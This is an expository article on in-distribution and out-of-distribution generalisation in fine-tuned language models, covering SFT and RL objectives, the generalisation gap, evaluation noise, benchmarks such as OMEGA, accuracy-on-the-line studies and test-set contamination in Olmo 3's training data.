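# In-Distribution and Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Fine-Tuned Language Models

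## Fine-tuning, test sets and the generalisation gap

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. People do it to make a model better at a particular kind of task, such as school mathematics or logic puzzles. The model usually improves on new questions of the kind it trained on. The same training may help a little, do nothing, or make the model worse on questions that differ from the training data in wording, difficulty or subject. Researchers call test questions in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same process as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ from it in some stated respect. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's ID and OOD scores.

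### How the training works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model processes an enormous amount of text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

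A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

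That further training is small by comparison. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a fully open model family, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report about 47 days of pretraining and related stages, and about nine days for everything afterwards. The model as it stood before the fine-tuning under study is the base model. (It need not be fresh from pretraining. Many experiments start from a model that its developer has already fine-tuned once.)

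Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers. Each training item pairs a prompt $x$ with a reference answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of that answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the next reference token, given the prompt and the reference tokens before it. Suppose the answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. It would produce the whole answer with probability 0.36, and the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. If the first probability rises to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.43. As Lambert points out, pretraining uses the same loss; the main changes in SFT are that the data is different and the prompt's tokens no longer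 count towards the loss. Because the loss depends only on the probabilities of the reference tokens, the model gets no credit for a correct answer in different words.

Reinforcement learning (RL) drops the reference wording. The model writes its own answers, called rollouts, and training maximises the average reward they receive:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\, r(x, y) \,]$$

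The reward $r$ can come from a second model that imitates human preferences. In research on reasoning, it more often comes from an automatic check, a method that *Tulu 3* (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The check might compare a final number with the known solution or run a program against unit tests, and the reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The check can also be more lenient than a string comparison. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes it as a test of whether the model's solution is equivalent to the true one, so a checker may accept both 1/2 and 0.5.

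In a common version of the procedure, the model writes several rollouts for one prompt, the checker scores each, and the update makes the better-scoring rollouts more probable and the worse ones less so. If every rollout passes, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing from that prompt. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the Olmo 3 developers therefore removed prompts that the model already solved too often.

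Both methods can update all of a model's weights or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices whose product is added to those weights.

Many of the answers in this kind of training contain a chain of thought (CoT), a series of reasoning steps written out before the final answer. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives a simple example. A boy has 5 cards and his brother has 3 fewer; how many do they have together? The model first writes that the brother has 5 − 3 = 2 cards, then that 5 + 2 = 7, and then answers 7. In SFT, the reference answer may include such steps or leave them out. If it includes them, the loss covers every token in them. A verifiable reward usually depends on the final answer, perhaps with a little extra for correct formatting, so the model can use any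 steps that lead to that answer.

### What a held-out test set measures

A model can do well on its training items by memorising them, so a fair test needs items it wasn't trained on. Researchers usually shuffle a dataset and split it into three parts. They train the model on the largest part, use the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate or when to stop training, and hold back the test set until the end.

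Splitting the data at random into training and test sets guards against memorised items but little else. The test items still share with the training items everything that the collection process held constant, such as the question templates, the range of difficulty and the source of facts. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a study of image classifiers, states that a low error on such a test set certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution.

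An experiment by Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, makes the distinction concrete. They trained models on arithmetic word problems that take one to five steps of inference. Fresh problems of one to five steps formed the ID test, and problems of six to eighteen steps formed the OOD test. A model could get every ID question right and still fail at step six, and no amount of reshuffling the one-to-five-step problems would reveal it. (Longer problems are only one way to leave the training distribution; new wording, new combinations of facts and new domains are others.)

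### The gap and how it changes

Write $A_{\text{ID}}$ for the model's accuracy on the ID test and $A_{\text{OOD}}$ for its accuracy on the OOD test. The generalisation gap is

$$G = A_{\text{ID}} - A_{\text{OOD}}$$

Mordig and colleagues use the term in this sense. Much of machine learning instead uses "generalisation gap" for the difference between training and test performance. Some papers also subtract in the opposite order. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) defines its "accuracy gap" as the shifted score minus the ordinary one, so a drop is negative.

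Now suppose someone makes a training intervention, a deliberate change to the data, the objective or the length of training, and compares the result with a baseline run that lacks the change. Let primes mark the scores after the intervention. Then

$$\Delta G = (A'_{\text{ID}} - A'_{\text{OOD}}) - (A_{\text{ID}} - A_{\text{OOD}}) = (A'_{\text{ID}} - A_{\text{ID}}) - (A'_{\text{OOD}} - A_{\text{OOD}})$$

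or, in words, the change in the gap equals the ID gain minus the OOD gain. It's a trivial piece of algebra, but it shows what the gap leaves out. Only the difference between the two gains survives the subtraction, and their size and direction disappear.

The invented numbers below illustrate the problem this causes. The baseline is an ordinary fine-tuned model, and the four rows under it are possible outcomes of an intervention.

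| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap | Change in gap from baseline run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before fine-tuning | 60% | 55% | 5 | – |
| Baseline run | 70% | 50% | 20 | – |
| Both scores rise equally | 80% | 60% | 20 | 0 |
| Only the ID score rises | 80% | 50% | 30 | +10 |
| Only the OOD score rises | 70% | 60% | 10 | −10 |
| The ID score falls | 60% | 50% | 10 | −10 |

When both scores rise by ten points, the gap stays the same, so a paper that reported only the gap would make a useful intervention look like a failure. When only the ID score rises, the gap widens even though the model hasn't got worse at anything. The last two rows have identical gaps, but in one the model has got better at unfamiliar questions, and in the other it has only got worse at familiar ones.

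Researchers in image classification encountered this problem early. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* warns that a classifier may close the gap while its individual accuracies fall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) requires a useful intervention both to raise accuracy on the shifted data and to raise it beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy would predict. Miller and colleagues recommend that papers report both accuracies.

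The gap alone is also insufficient for fine-tuned language models because the base model can often already do the task to some extent. The base model in the top row of the table scored 55% on the OOD test, so the baseline run's 50% is a five-point loss. The model whose ID score falls looks even worse in this comparison. It is no better than the base model on the ID test and five points worse on the OOD test, yet its gap is only half the baseline run's.

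Mordig and colleagues found that SFT pushed OOD accuracy below that of the base model on some of their datasets. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same on unfamiliar datasets for summarisation and question generation, but not for classification. To know what an intervention did, readers therefore need the in-distribution and OOD accuracy of the intervention run, the baseline run and the base model.

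Even then, unequal gains alone do not show what caused them. For instance, the training data may contain facts needed for one test set but not the other.

### Ceilings and small test sets

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model that already scores near the top has little room to improve. In experiments by Mordig and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B solved every one-step arithmetic problem before any training. On problems of eleven or more steps, RL raised its accuracy from 44% to 87%. Because accuracy on the one-step problems could not rise, these results don't show that the training worked better on hard problems than on easy ones.

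One response is to rescale the scores, as Miller and colleagues do with the probit, a transformation that stretches the ends of the accuracy range. The log-odds has much the same effect and is easier to compute by hand. A rise from 90% to 95% takes the odds of a correct answer from 9 to 19, a factor of about 2.1. Starting from 50%, the same factor leads to about 68%. If a run's ID score rises from 90% to 95% while its OOD score rises from 50% to 60%, the OOD score gains more in percentage points and the gap shrinks by five points, but the odds of a correct answer rise by a larger factor on the ID set. Neither scale is the correct one, so a conclusion that depends on which is used is probably weak.

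Chance is the other difficulty. A test set is a sample of the questions that someone might have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For $n$ independent right-or-wrong questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$SE = \sqrt{A(1 - A)/n}$$

and a 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. At 50% accuracy, 5,000 questions give an interval of about 1.4 points either way. HumanEval, a well-known set of 164 programming problems, gives nearly 8. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Where several of them concern the same passage of text, Miller found that the true standard error can be three times the naive one.

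Some popular tests are far smaller. The mathematics competition AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across repeated runs of small models on such tests, with only the random seed for sampling answers changed. On AIME 2024, the improvements reported for several RL methods fell within the range over which their shared starting model's score varied by chance. The base model's score should be measured as carefully as the fine-tuned model's, which doesn't always happen.

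A change in the gap is noisier than any single accuracy because it combines four accuracies, and their errors add up. In the table row where only the ID score rises, the gap changes by ten points. If each test set has 164 questions and we treat the four scores as independent, the 95% interval around that change extends about 14 points either way, so the intervention may have had no effect.

Comparing two models question by question on the same test set reduces noise, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and that shared variation cancels. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval for an unpaired comparison to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many sampled answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. When measuring the generalisation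 gap, researchers can pair the intervention with the baseline run on the ID questions and, separately, on the OOD questions. They can't pair ID results with OOD results, because the two tests contain different questions.

Many comparisons skip these steps. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) re-analysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found that three of the eight differences between adjacent models were not statistically significant. These intervals also don't account for random variation in training. Two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed can reach different accuracies, so when a study compares a single run of an intervention with a single baseline run, part of the apparent effect may come from the seed.

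## What makes a test set out-of-distribution

Any two sets of questions differ in some respect, so the term "out-of-distribution" means little until someone states what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning agents, for which the term can mean a change in the starting conditions, in how the agent observes its surroundings, in the effects of its actions, or in its rewards.

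For language models, most differences between training and test data fall into a few kinds. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on English word problems from one school textbook, each taking two to four steps of arithmetic. The table gives invented test questions for this model.

| What changes | Test question |
|---|---|
| Only the item | An unseen problem from the same textbook |
| The instructions | A similar problem that asks for the answer in Roman numerals |
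| The difficulty | A problem that takes eight steps |
| The combination of known parts | A problem that needs both percentages and unit conversion, which the textbook used only separately |
| The dataset | A word problem from another publisher's exam |
| The domain | A question from a medical licensing exam |

An unseen problem from the same textbook is in-distribution (ID). Researchers have used "OOD" for all the other rows, although those rows have little in common. A model that has learned arithmetic properly ought to solve eight-step problems, but nobody would expect arithmetic practice to teach it medicine.

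The size of the effect varies even within a row. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports a language model's accuracy before and after various changes to its prompts. On one sentence-completion task, rephrased templates cut accuracy from 98% to 71%, and a change of language cut it to 83%. On MMLU, new symbols for the answer options cost five points. On another task, longer inputs cost one point. (The altered versions of the puzzles Sokoban and General Points, which come up later, also belong in the row for instructions.)

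A switch to another dataset is harder to interpret because it usually changes several things at once. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one test about Wikipedia articles and another about Amazon reviews. The two differ in subject and style, and perhaps also in how the crowdworkers wrote the questions.

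### Where papers draw the line

Papers also disagree about which differences count. Lobo and colleagues treat any test dataset in the same category as the fine-tuning data as in-distribution, which they call a slight abuse of notation. Under this rule, questions from Indian medical entrance exams are in-distribution for a model fine-tuned on questions from American medical licensing exams.

Others are much stricter. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on one dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and counted seven other datasets for the same task as OOD. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and counted 15 other question-answering datasets as OOD, several of which also draw on Wikipedia.

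Classifying a test set as ID or OOD can change the reported gap for the same model. For example, a model might score 70% on the American medical exam it trained for, 55% on the Indian one and 50% on school mathematics. If both medical exams are ID, their average is 62.5%, which is 12.5 points above the mathematics score. If only the American exam is ID, the other two tests average 52.5% and the gap is 17.5 points. Either convention is defensible, but gaps from papers that use different ones aren't comparable.

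It is also hard to predict which change of dataset will reduce performance most. Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, on each of five commonsense benchmarks and tested it on the other four. On PIQA, which covers only physical objects and what people do with them, models trained on other benchmarks fell just 7 to 17% short of the model trained on PIQA itself. On Social IQA, which is about people's actions, the shortfall was 31 to 36%. Kejriwal and Shen had expected the largest losses on benchmarks with narrow subjects like these.

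Unlike the generalisation gap, these losses compare two models on the same questions. This is an advantage of Kejriwal and Shen's design, because a hard test set lowers both models' scores, so its difficulty is less likely to be mistaken for a failure to generalise.

### OMEGA's three axes

Sun, Hu and colleagues avoided much of this ambiguity in *OMEGA*, a 2025 mathematics benchmark, by generating the training and test questions themselves. They wrote 40 problem templates, each with its own measure of complexity, such as the number of vertices of a polygon, and used them to build matched training sets, ID tests and OOD tests along three axes.

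The exploratory axis tests a model on more complex versions of the problems it trained on. A model might train on counting the rectangles inside a regular octagon and then be tested on a dodecagon. In the main experiments, models trained on complexity levels 1 and 2, and the OOD test used higher levels.

On the compositional axis, the model trains on two skills separately and the test requires both. For example, it learns to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers and, in other problems, the roots of a polynomial. It is then tested on finding the GCD of two polynomials. Sun and colleagues excluded test questions that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other.

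The transformative axis keeps the type of problem but makes the practised method fail. One training problem asks for the roots of $-36x^3 + 272x^2 - 412x - 240$. The standard method is to list the possible rational roots and try them, which leads to 3, 5 and −4/9. The corresponding test problem is

$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0$$

This equation has no rational roots, so the list is useless. But the substitution $x = t - 2/t$ turns it into $t^5 - 32/t^5 = 4$, a quadratic in $t^5$. Its solutions are $t^5 = 8$ and $t^5 = -4$, and both give the real root $x = 2^{3/5} - 2^{2/5}$, or about 0.196.

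Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. Exploratory generalisation was the most successful. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% on the ID test and reached 83% on harder puzzles. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points on the ID test and 8 points on the OOD test. On the hardest GCD problems, accuracy stayed at 3% even when training included every easier level.

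(The paper concludes that RL narrows the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. The geometry figures imply the opposite, since an ID gain of 31 points and an OOD gain of 8 widen the gap by 23.)

On the compositional axis, accuracy improved much more on the separate skills than on their combinations. Accuracy on polygon-rotation problems rose from 13% to 69%, while accuracy on problems that combined two skills typically rose by less than six points. In further trials, accuracy rose by 7.5 to 15 points on some pairs of closely related skills, and replacing one or both skills shrank or erased the gain.

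Transformative accuracy stayed low, often at 0%. One setting improved by ten points, but only because the old method still worked on some of the simpler test problems. In another setting, on matrix rank, the ID score rose by 56 points and the OOD score fell by 30.

These results come from one small model and a short training run, so they are better evidence about the differences between the axes than about the limits of RL. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) built a coding benchmark with the same three axes and included problem families that the base model failed in every attempt. On some of these families, the model received almost no reward for a long time during RL, and then its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The rise was on the kind of problem used in training, so it doesn't contradict OMEGA's results on transfer, but it suggests that a lack of improvement may be partly due to when training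 stopped.

### New combinations and new steps

"Harder" and "newly combined" can each describe two different situations. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) distinguish these situations mathematically. Their model writes out its reasoning in $T$ steps of $k$ tokens each, and has trained on the individual steps but never on the whole chain. For example, it may have been trained to translate English into French and French into German, then be tested on translating English into German by way of French.

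Let $R_i$ be the model's expected loss on step $i$ as that step occurs in training. Let $d_i$ be the largest difference that any model of the same class could show between its loss on the training version of the step and its loss on the version in the target task. The results of Liang and colleagues then imply that

$$R_{\text{target}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} (R_i + d_i)$$

where $R_{\text{target}}$ is the expected loss on the final answer and $B$ is the maximum loss per token. If the steps are familiar and only their combination is new, every $d_i$ is zero, and a model that is good enough at each step will also be good at the whole task. If the steps themselves have changed, the extra terms remain however well the model learned its training data.

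Liang and colleagues found that models trained with written steps could solve new combinations, while OMEGA's compositional scores barely changed. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Liang and colleagues' theory covers problems in which the model applies steps one after another, and OMEGA leaves those problems out.

Second, Mordig and colleagues saw large RL gains on longer problems, while OMEGA found none on its hardest GCD problems. The longer problems repeat the same kinds of inference more times. OMEGA measures the complexity of a GCD problem by the size of its answer, so its harder problems probably involve larger numbers and therefore different steps. This difference may explain some of the contrast in results, although the two studies also used different models and training data.

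### What the base model already knew

So far "distribution" has meant the distribution of the fine-tuning data. But a question that differs completely from the fine-tuning data may closely resemble something in the pretraining data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust for this reason and still fail when its goals or the form of the interaction change.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, found that most studies looked at the shift between fine-tuning and test data, and far fewer made this second comparison, between pretraining and test data. To be sure that a test was new to a model, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, then added errors to the test stories. This method cannot be used with a large commercial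 model.

The practical substitute is to test the base model. Mordig and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B on arithmetic problems of one to five steps. On problems of eleven or more steps, Qwen's accuracy rose from 69% to 75%, a gain of 6 points, and Llama's rose from 3% to 27%, a gain of 24. Without the base models' scores, the training would seem to have generalised far better in Qwen. For Qwen, the longer problems were "out-of-distribution" only in the sense that the fine-tuning data didn't include them.

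The matrix problems in OMEGA show the opposite error. The base model solved 70% of the transformative test, and the fine-tuned model solved 40%. A reader who didn't know the base model's score would think 40% was a success compared with the zeros elsewhere on that axis.

A base model may score highly on a test set because it learned a general method in pretraining or because the test questions were in its training data. Checking for the second explanation requires searching the training corpora for duplicates.

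### Similarity as a measure of distance

It would be convenient to replace these categories with a number. One candidate is embedding similarity. An embedding model converts each question into a list of numbers, a vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar content. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then measures how close the questions are:

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

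A test set could be called OOD if its questions have low similarity to their nearest training items. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, uses a related argument. It estimates that its images have at most 5% semantic overlap with the training data of the great majority of open models, and treats this as evidence that the images are OOD.

Such a measure can detect a change of topic but miss a change in the method a question requires. The two polynomial problems above would probably have similar embeddings, since both require finding the roots of a polynomial, yet practice on one helped little with the other. Conversely, a word problem about trains and one about bank accounts may be far apart by this measure but require the same calculation.

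Even a perfect distance between distributions would predict little on its own. Miller and colleagues discuss classical guarantees of the form

$$|A_{\text{ID}} - A_{\text{OOD}}| \le d(D, D')$$

where $d$ is a distance between the two distributions, $D$ and $D'$. If $d$ is 0.3 and ID accuracy is 80%, OOD accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The quantity $d_i$ in the analysis by Liang and colleagues is closer to what one wants, because it depends on how models' losses change and not on how the text looks. But it is a maximum over every possible model in the class, which nobody can readily compute for a large language model.

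### Accuracy on the line

In practice, a model's ID accuracy often predicts its OOD accuracy much better than such guarantees would suggest. Miller and colleagues plotted the two accuracies of many image classifiers against each other on probit-scaled axes. For 1,060 models trained on the image dataset CIFAR-10, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line when the OOD test was CIFAR-10.2, a later imitation of it ($R^2 = 0.997$). More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

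The line provides a baseline for judging an intervention. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* introduced the term effective robustness for a model's height above it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the predicted OOD accuracy as

$$\beta(A_{\text{ID}}) = \text{expit}(w \cdot \text{logit}(A_{\text{ID}}) + b)$$

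and effective robustness as

$$\rho = A_{\text{OOD}} - \beta(A_{\text{ID}})$$

Here $\text{logit}(x) = \ln(x/(1-x))$ is the log-odds, expit is its inverse, and $w$ and $b$ come from a regression on a set of baseline models. Suppose $w = 1$ and $b = -1$. A model with 80% ID accuracy should then get about 60% on the OOD test, and one with 90% should get about 77%. An intervention that moves a model from the first pair of accuracies to the second shrinks the gap from about 20 points to 13, but the model's effective robustness is zero both before and after, because the intervention improved it at the task in general and gave no extra improvement on unfamiliar questions.

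The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can fail, even for images. On tissue samples from different hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracy ranging from about 50% to 95%. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced a negative correlation by combining wrong labels with misleading features, provided that the models trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels.

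How robust a model appears also depends on which test set counts as ID. Shi and colleagues compared image models trained on two different datasets and found that each group appeared more robust when the ID test set came from the other group's training data. This result complicates comparisons between language models with different pretraining.

Most of the early evidence came from images, but later studies found similar patterns in language models. Awadalla and colleagues tested over 350 question-answering models and found that fully fine-tuned models followed a common trend regardless of architecture. Models that answered from the prompt without fine-tuning lay well above that trend. GPT-type models had lower effective robustness when trained on 1,024 examples than when trained on 16. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) had already reported that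 pretrained models lose effective robustness during fine-tuning, even while their in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy both rise.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that question-answering models fine-tuned from different base models shared one line, and suggested that their pretraining data was fairly similar. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, support the idea that pretraining data matters most. They compared losses instead of accuracies across more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, but changing the model's size or architecture hardly moved it. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that ID loss predicted OOD loss better than the geometry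 of a model's internal representations did. However, neither of these last two studies is about fine-tuning.

Boglioni and colleagues tested fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they predicted accuracy on every OOD set from ID accuracy and recorded how far the true score lay above or below the prediction. These differences were positively correlated for some pairs of OOD sets and negatively correlated for others, and the sign for the same pair could differ between models. If robustness were a single property, the correlations would tend to be positive for all pairs. One model trained on 128 examples scored 86.0% on one OOD set and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The study covers only one task, but it is a good reason to distrust any claim about OOD generalisation that rests on a single test set.

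None of these language-model studies used RL on reasoning problems, and OMEGA gives some reason to doubt that the line would hold there. If it did, OOD accuracy would rise with ID accuracy, but on the matrix problems RL raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

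## How shared facts and duplicate questions raise test scores

Even after exact copies of the test questions are removed from the training data, a model can still train on reworded versions of them. Early evidence came from open-domain question answering, in which a model answers short factual questions without an accompanying passage. High scores seemed to mean that a model had stored many facts in pretraining or was good at finding them in Wikipedia.

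Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked three popular datasets. Natural Questions and WebQuestions consist of search-engine queries, and TriviaQA comes from trivia websites. Each had a random split and no exact duplicates. Even so, 58% of the test answers in WebQuestions, 64% in Natural Questions and 72% in TriviaQA were also answers to some training question.

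A test question can share an answer with a training question by coincidence, since many unrelated questions have the answer "India". Lewis and colleagues therefore took 1,000 test questions from each dataset and compared them by hand with training questions that had similar answers. Depending on the dataset, 27.5% to 33.6% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set. For example, one test question was "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and the training set contained "who played pink in the movie the wall". Of 100 such pairs examined more closely, 81 differed by only a word or two.

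They then scored several models separately on each class of question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions.

| Model | All questions | Paraphrase of the question in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
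| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Fusion-in-Decoder retrieves 100 Wikipedia passages for each question, while T5-11B and BART answer from their weights alone. The nearest-neighbour system, which only finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer, did as well as BART. Questions that paraphrased a training question made up about a third of the test and contributed roughly 22 of BART's 26.5 points.

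The columns don't isolate the effect of overlap, though. As Lewis and colleagues note, common answers such as countries and public figures are more likely to appear in the training set, so the questions in the last column are probably harder anyway. Even Fusion-in-Decoder, which could look up information, dropped to 34.5% on those questions.

Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, tested BART on SQuAD without the Wikipedia passages that normally accompany its questions. Only 1% of the test questions had a paraphrase in training, and BART's accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 23 to 30% on the other three datasets. Some of that difference may be due to the missing passages. BART's answers on WebQuestions are better evidence. Of its 609 correct answers, 604 were also training answers, and the other five recombined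 words from the question and from training answers. Overall, 88.5% of BART's answers were also training answers, although only 59.3% of the correct answers to the test questions were.

The overlap was larger still in ELI5, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" that call for paragraph-length answers. Its creators had tried to filter out similar questions by comparing their words, but *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) found a paraphrase in the training set for 81% of the 300 validation questions that annotators checked. An automatic paraphrase detector found one for only 46% of the same questions.

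The overlap's effect on ELI5 scores is less clear. Copying the longest answer from the seven most similar training questions beat two earlier systems on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with reference answers. But Krishna and colleagues' own system scored about the same on questions with a training paraphrase (24.3) as on questions without one (24.8). This doesn't show that the duplicates were harmless, because ROUGE-L was a poor measure of answer quality. The system scored higher than human-written answers that people strongly preferred.

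Nor does every shared fact raise a score. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that trained on medical questions requiring chains of up to three facts. Its accuracy was 82.0% on test questions that shared no fact with training and 78.4% on those that shared a chain of three, with no clear trend in between. The comparison is a little unfair, because a question that shares three facts must contain at least three, which rules out the shortest questions. Only 1% of the test questions were of this kind, too. Still, if the shared facts had been doing most of the work, accuracy should have risen with overlap. (Perhaps the model already knew most of them from pretraining.)

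### Semantic duplicates

Researchers call it contamination when test items end up in a model's training data. Much of the early work looked for word-for-word copies. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments that planted test items in pretraining data. In these experiments, larger models made more use of the copies, and so did models trained on more repetitions of them.

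Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use a looser, more functional definition. A training item is a semantic duplicate of a test item if the wording differs but learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. They call training on such items soft contamination.

One example comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. The test problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. A problem in the training data asks for the largest sum of any contiguous stretch of a list of integers. If you replace every 0 with +1 and every 1 with −1, the test problem becomes a case of the training problem. In 1000110, for example, the best substring is 000, with a sum of 3. The two problems share few words, so a search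 for matching phrases would miss the pair.

It's debatable whether this should count as contamination, since the model has arguably learned a standard algorithm, which is the purpose of programming practice. Pairs like this are common. When Spiesberger and colleagues sorted the duplicates they had found, 43% of the MBPP pairs and 63% of the pairs from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, had different problem statements but the same underlying algorithm. Near-verbatim copies made up 2% of the MBPP pairs and 15% of the CodeForces pairs. A stricter definition would therefore lower the prevalence figures considerably.

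### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Such a search is only possible when the training data is public, as it is for Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all the data used to fine-tune its Instruct version and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test problem, they took up to 100 texts from each of five training datasets, chosen from the 0.1% of that dataset with the highest embedding similarity to the problem. They used Gemini 3 Flash to check whether each text was a semantic duplicate, then rechecked the flagged pairs with a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro.

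Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The CodeForces figure falls to 28.4% when only each problem's closest match is counted.

Of the study's other two benchmarks, MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, had no duplicates. But the RL data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error. Olmo 3's published ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during RL. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase, although RL might have raised the score without them.

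Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of exact or equivalent pairs. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test problem was only a special case of the training problem. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. They describe their prevalence estimates as lower bounds because of the missed pairs and the 1% sample.

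That is convincing for MBPP, where 40% of the candidate pairs were duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could produce, but I'd be more careful about CodeForces.

A problem counts as contaminated if any of its roughly 500 candidate pairs passes, so a false-positive rate of 0.3% would produce more than one false flag per problem on average. A hand check of 190 pairs is too small to measure a rate that low, so the CodeForces figure depends on the second model's recheck.

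Standard filters removed very few of these duplicates. Most developers look for shared strings of text, such as any run of 13 words that appears in both a training item and a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues applied the published filters of several developers to the pairs they had found. The best single filter, a search for matching 50-character strings, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. (The test is slightly stacked against the filters, since the Olmo team had already filtered this data and the easiest cases were probably gone.)

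### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

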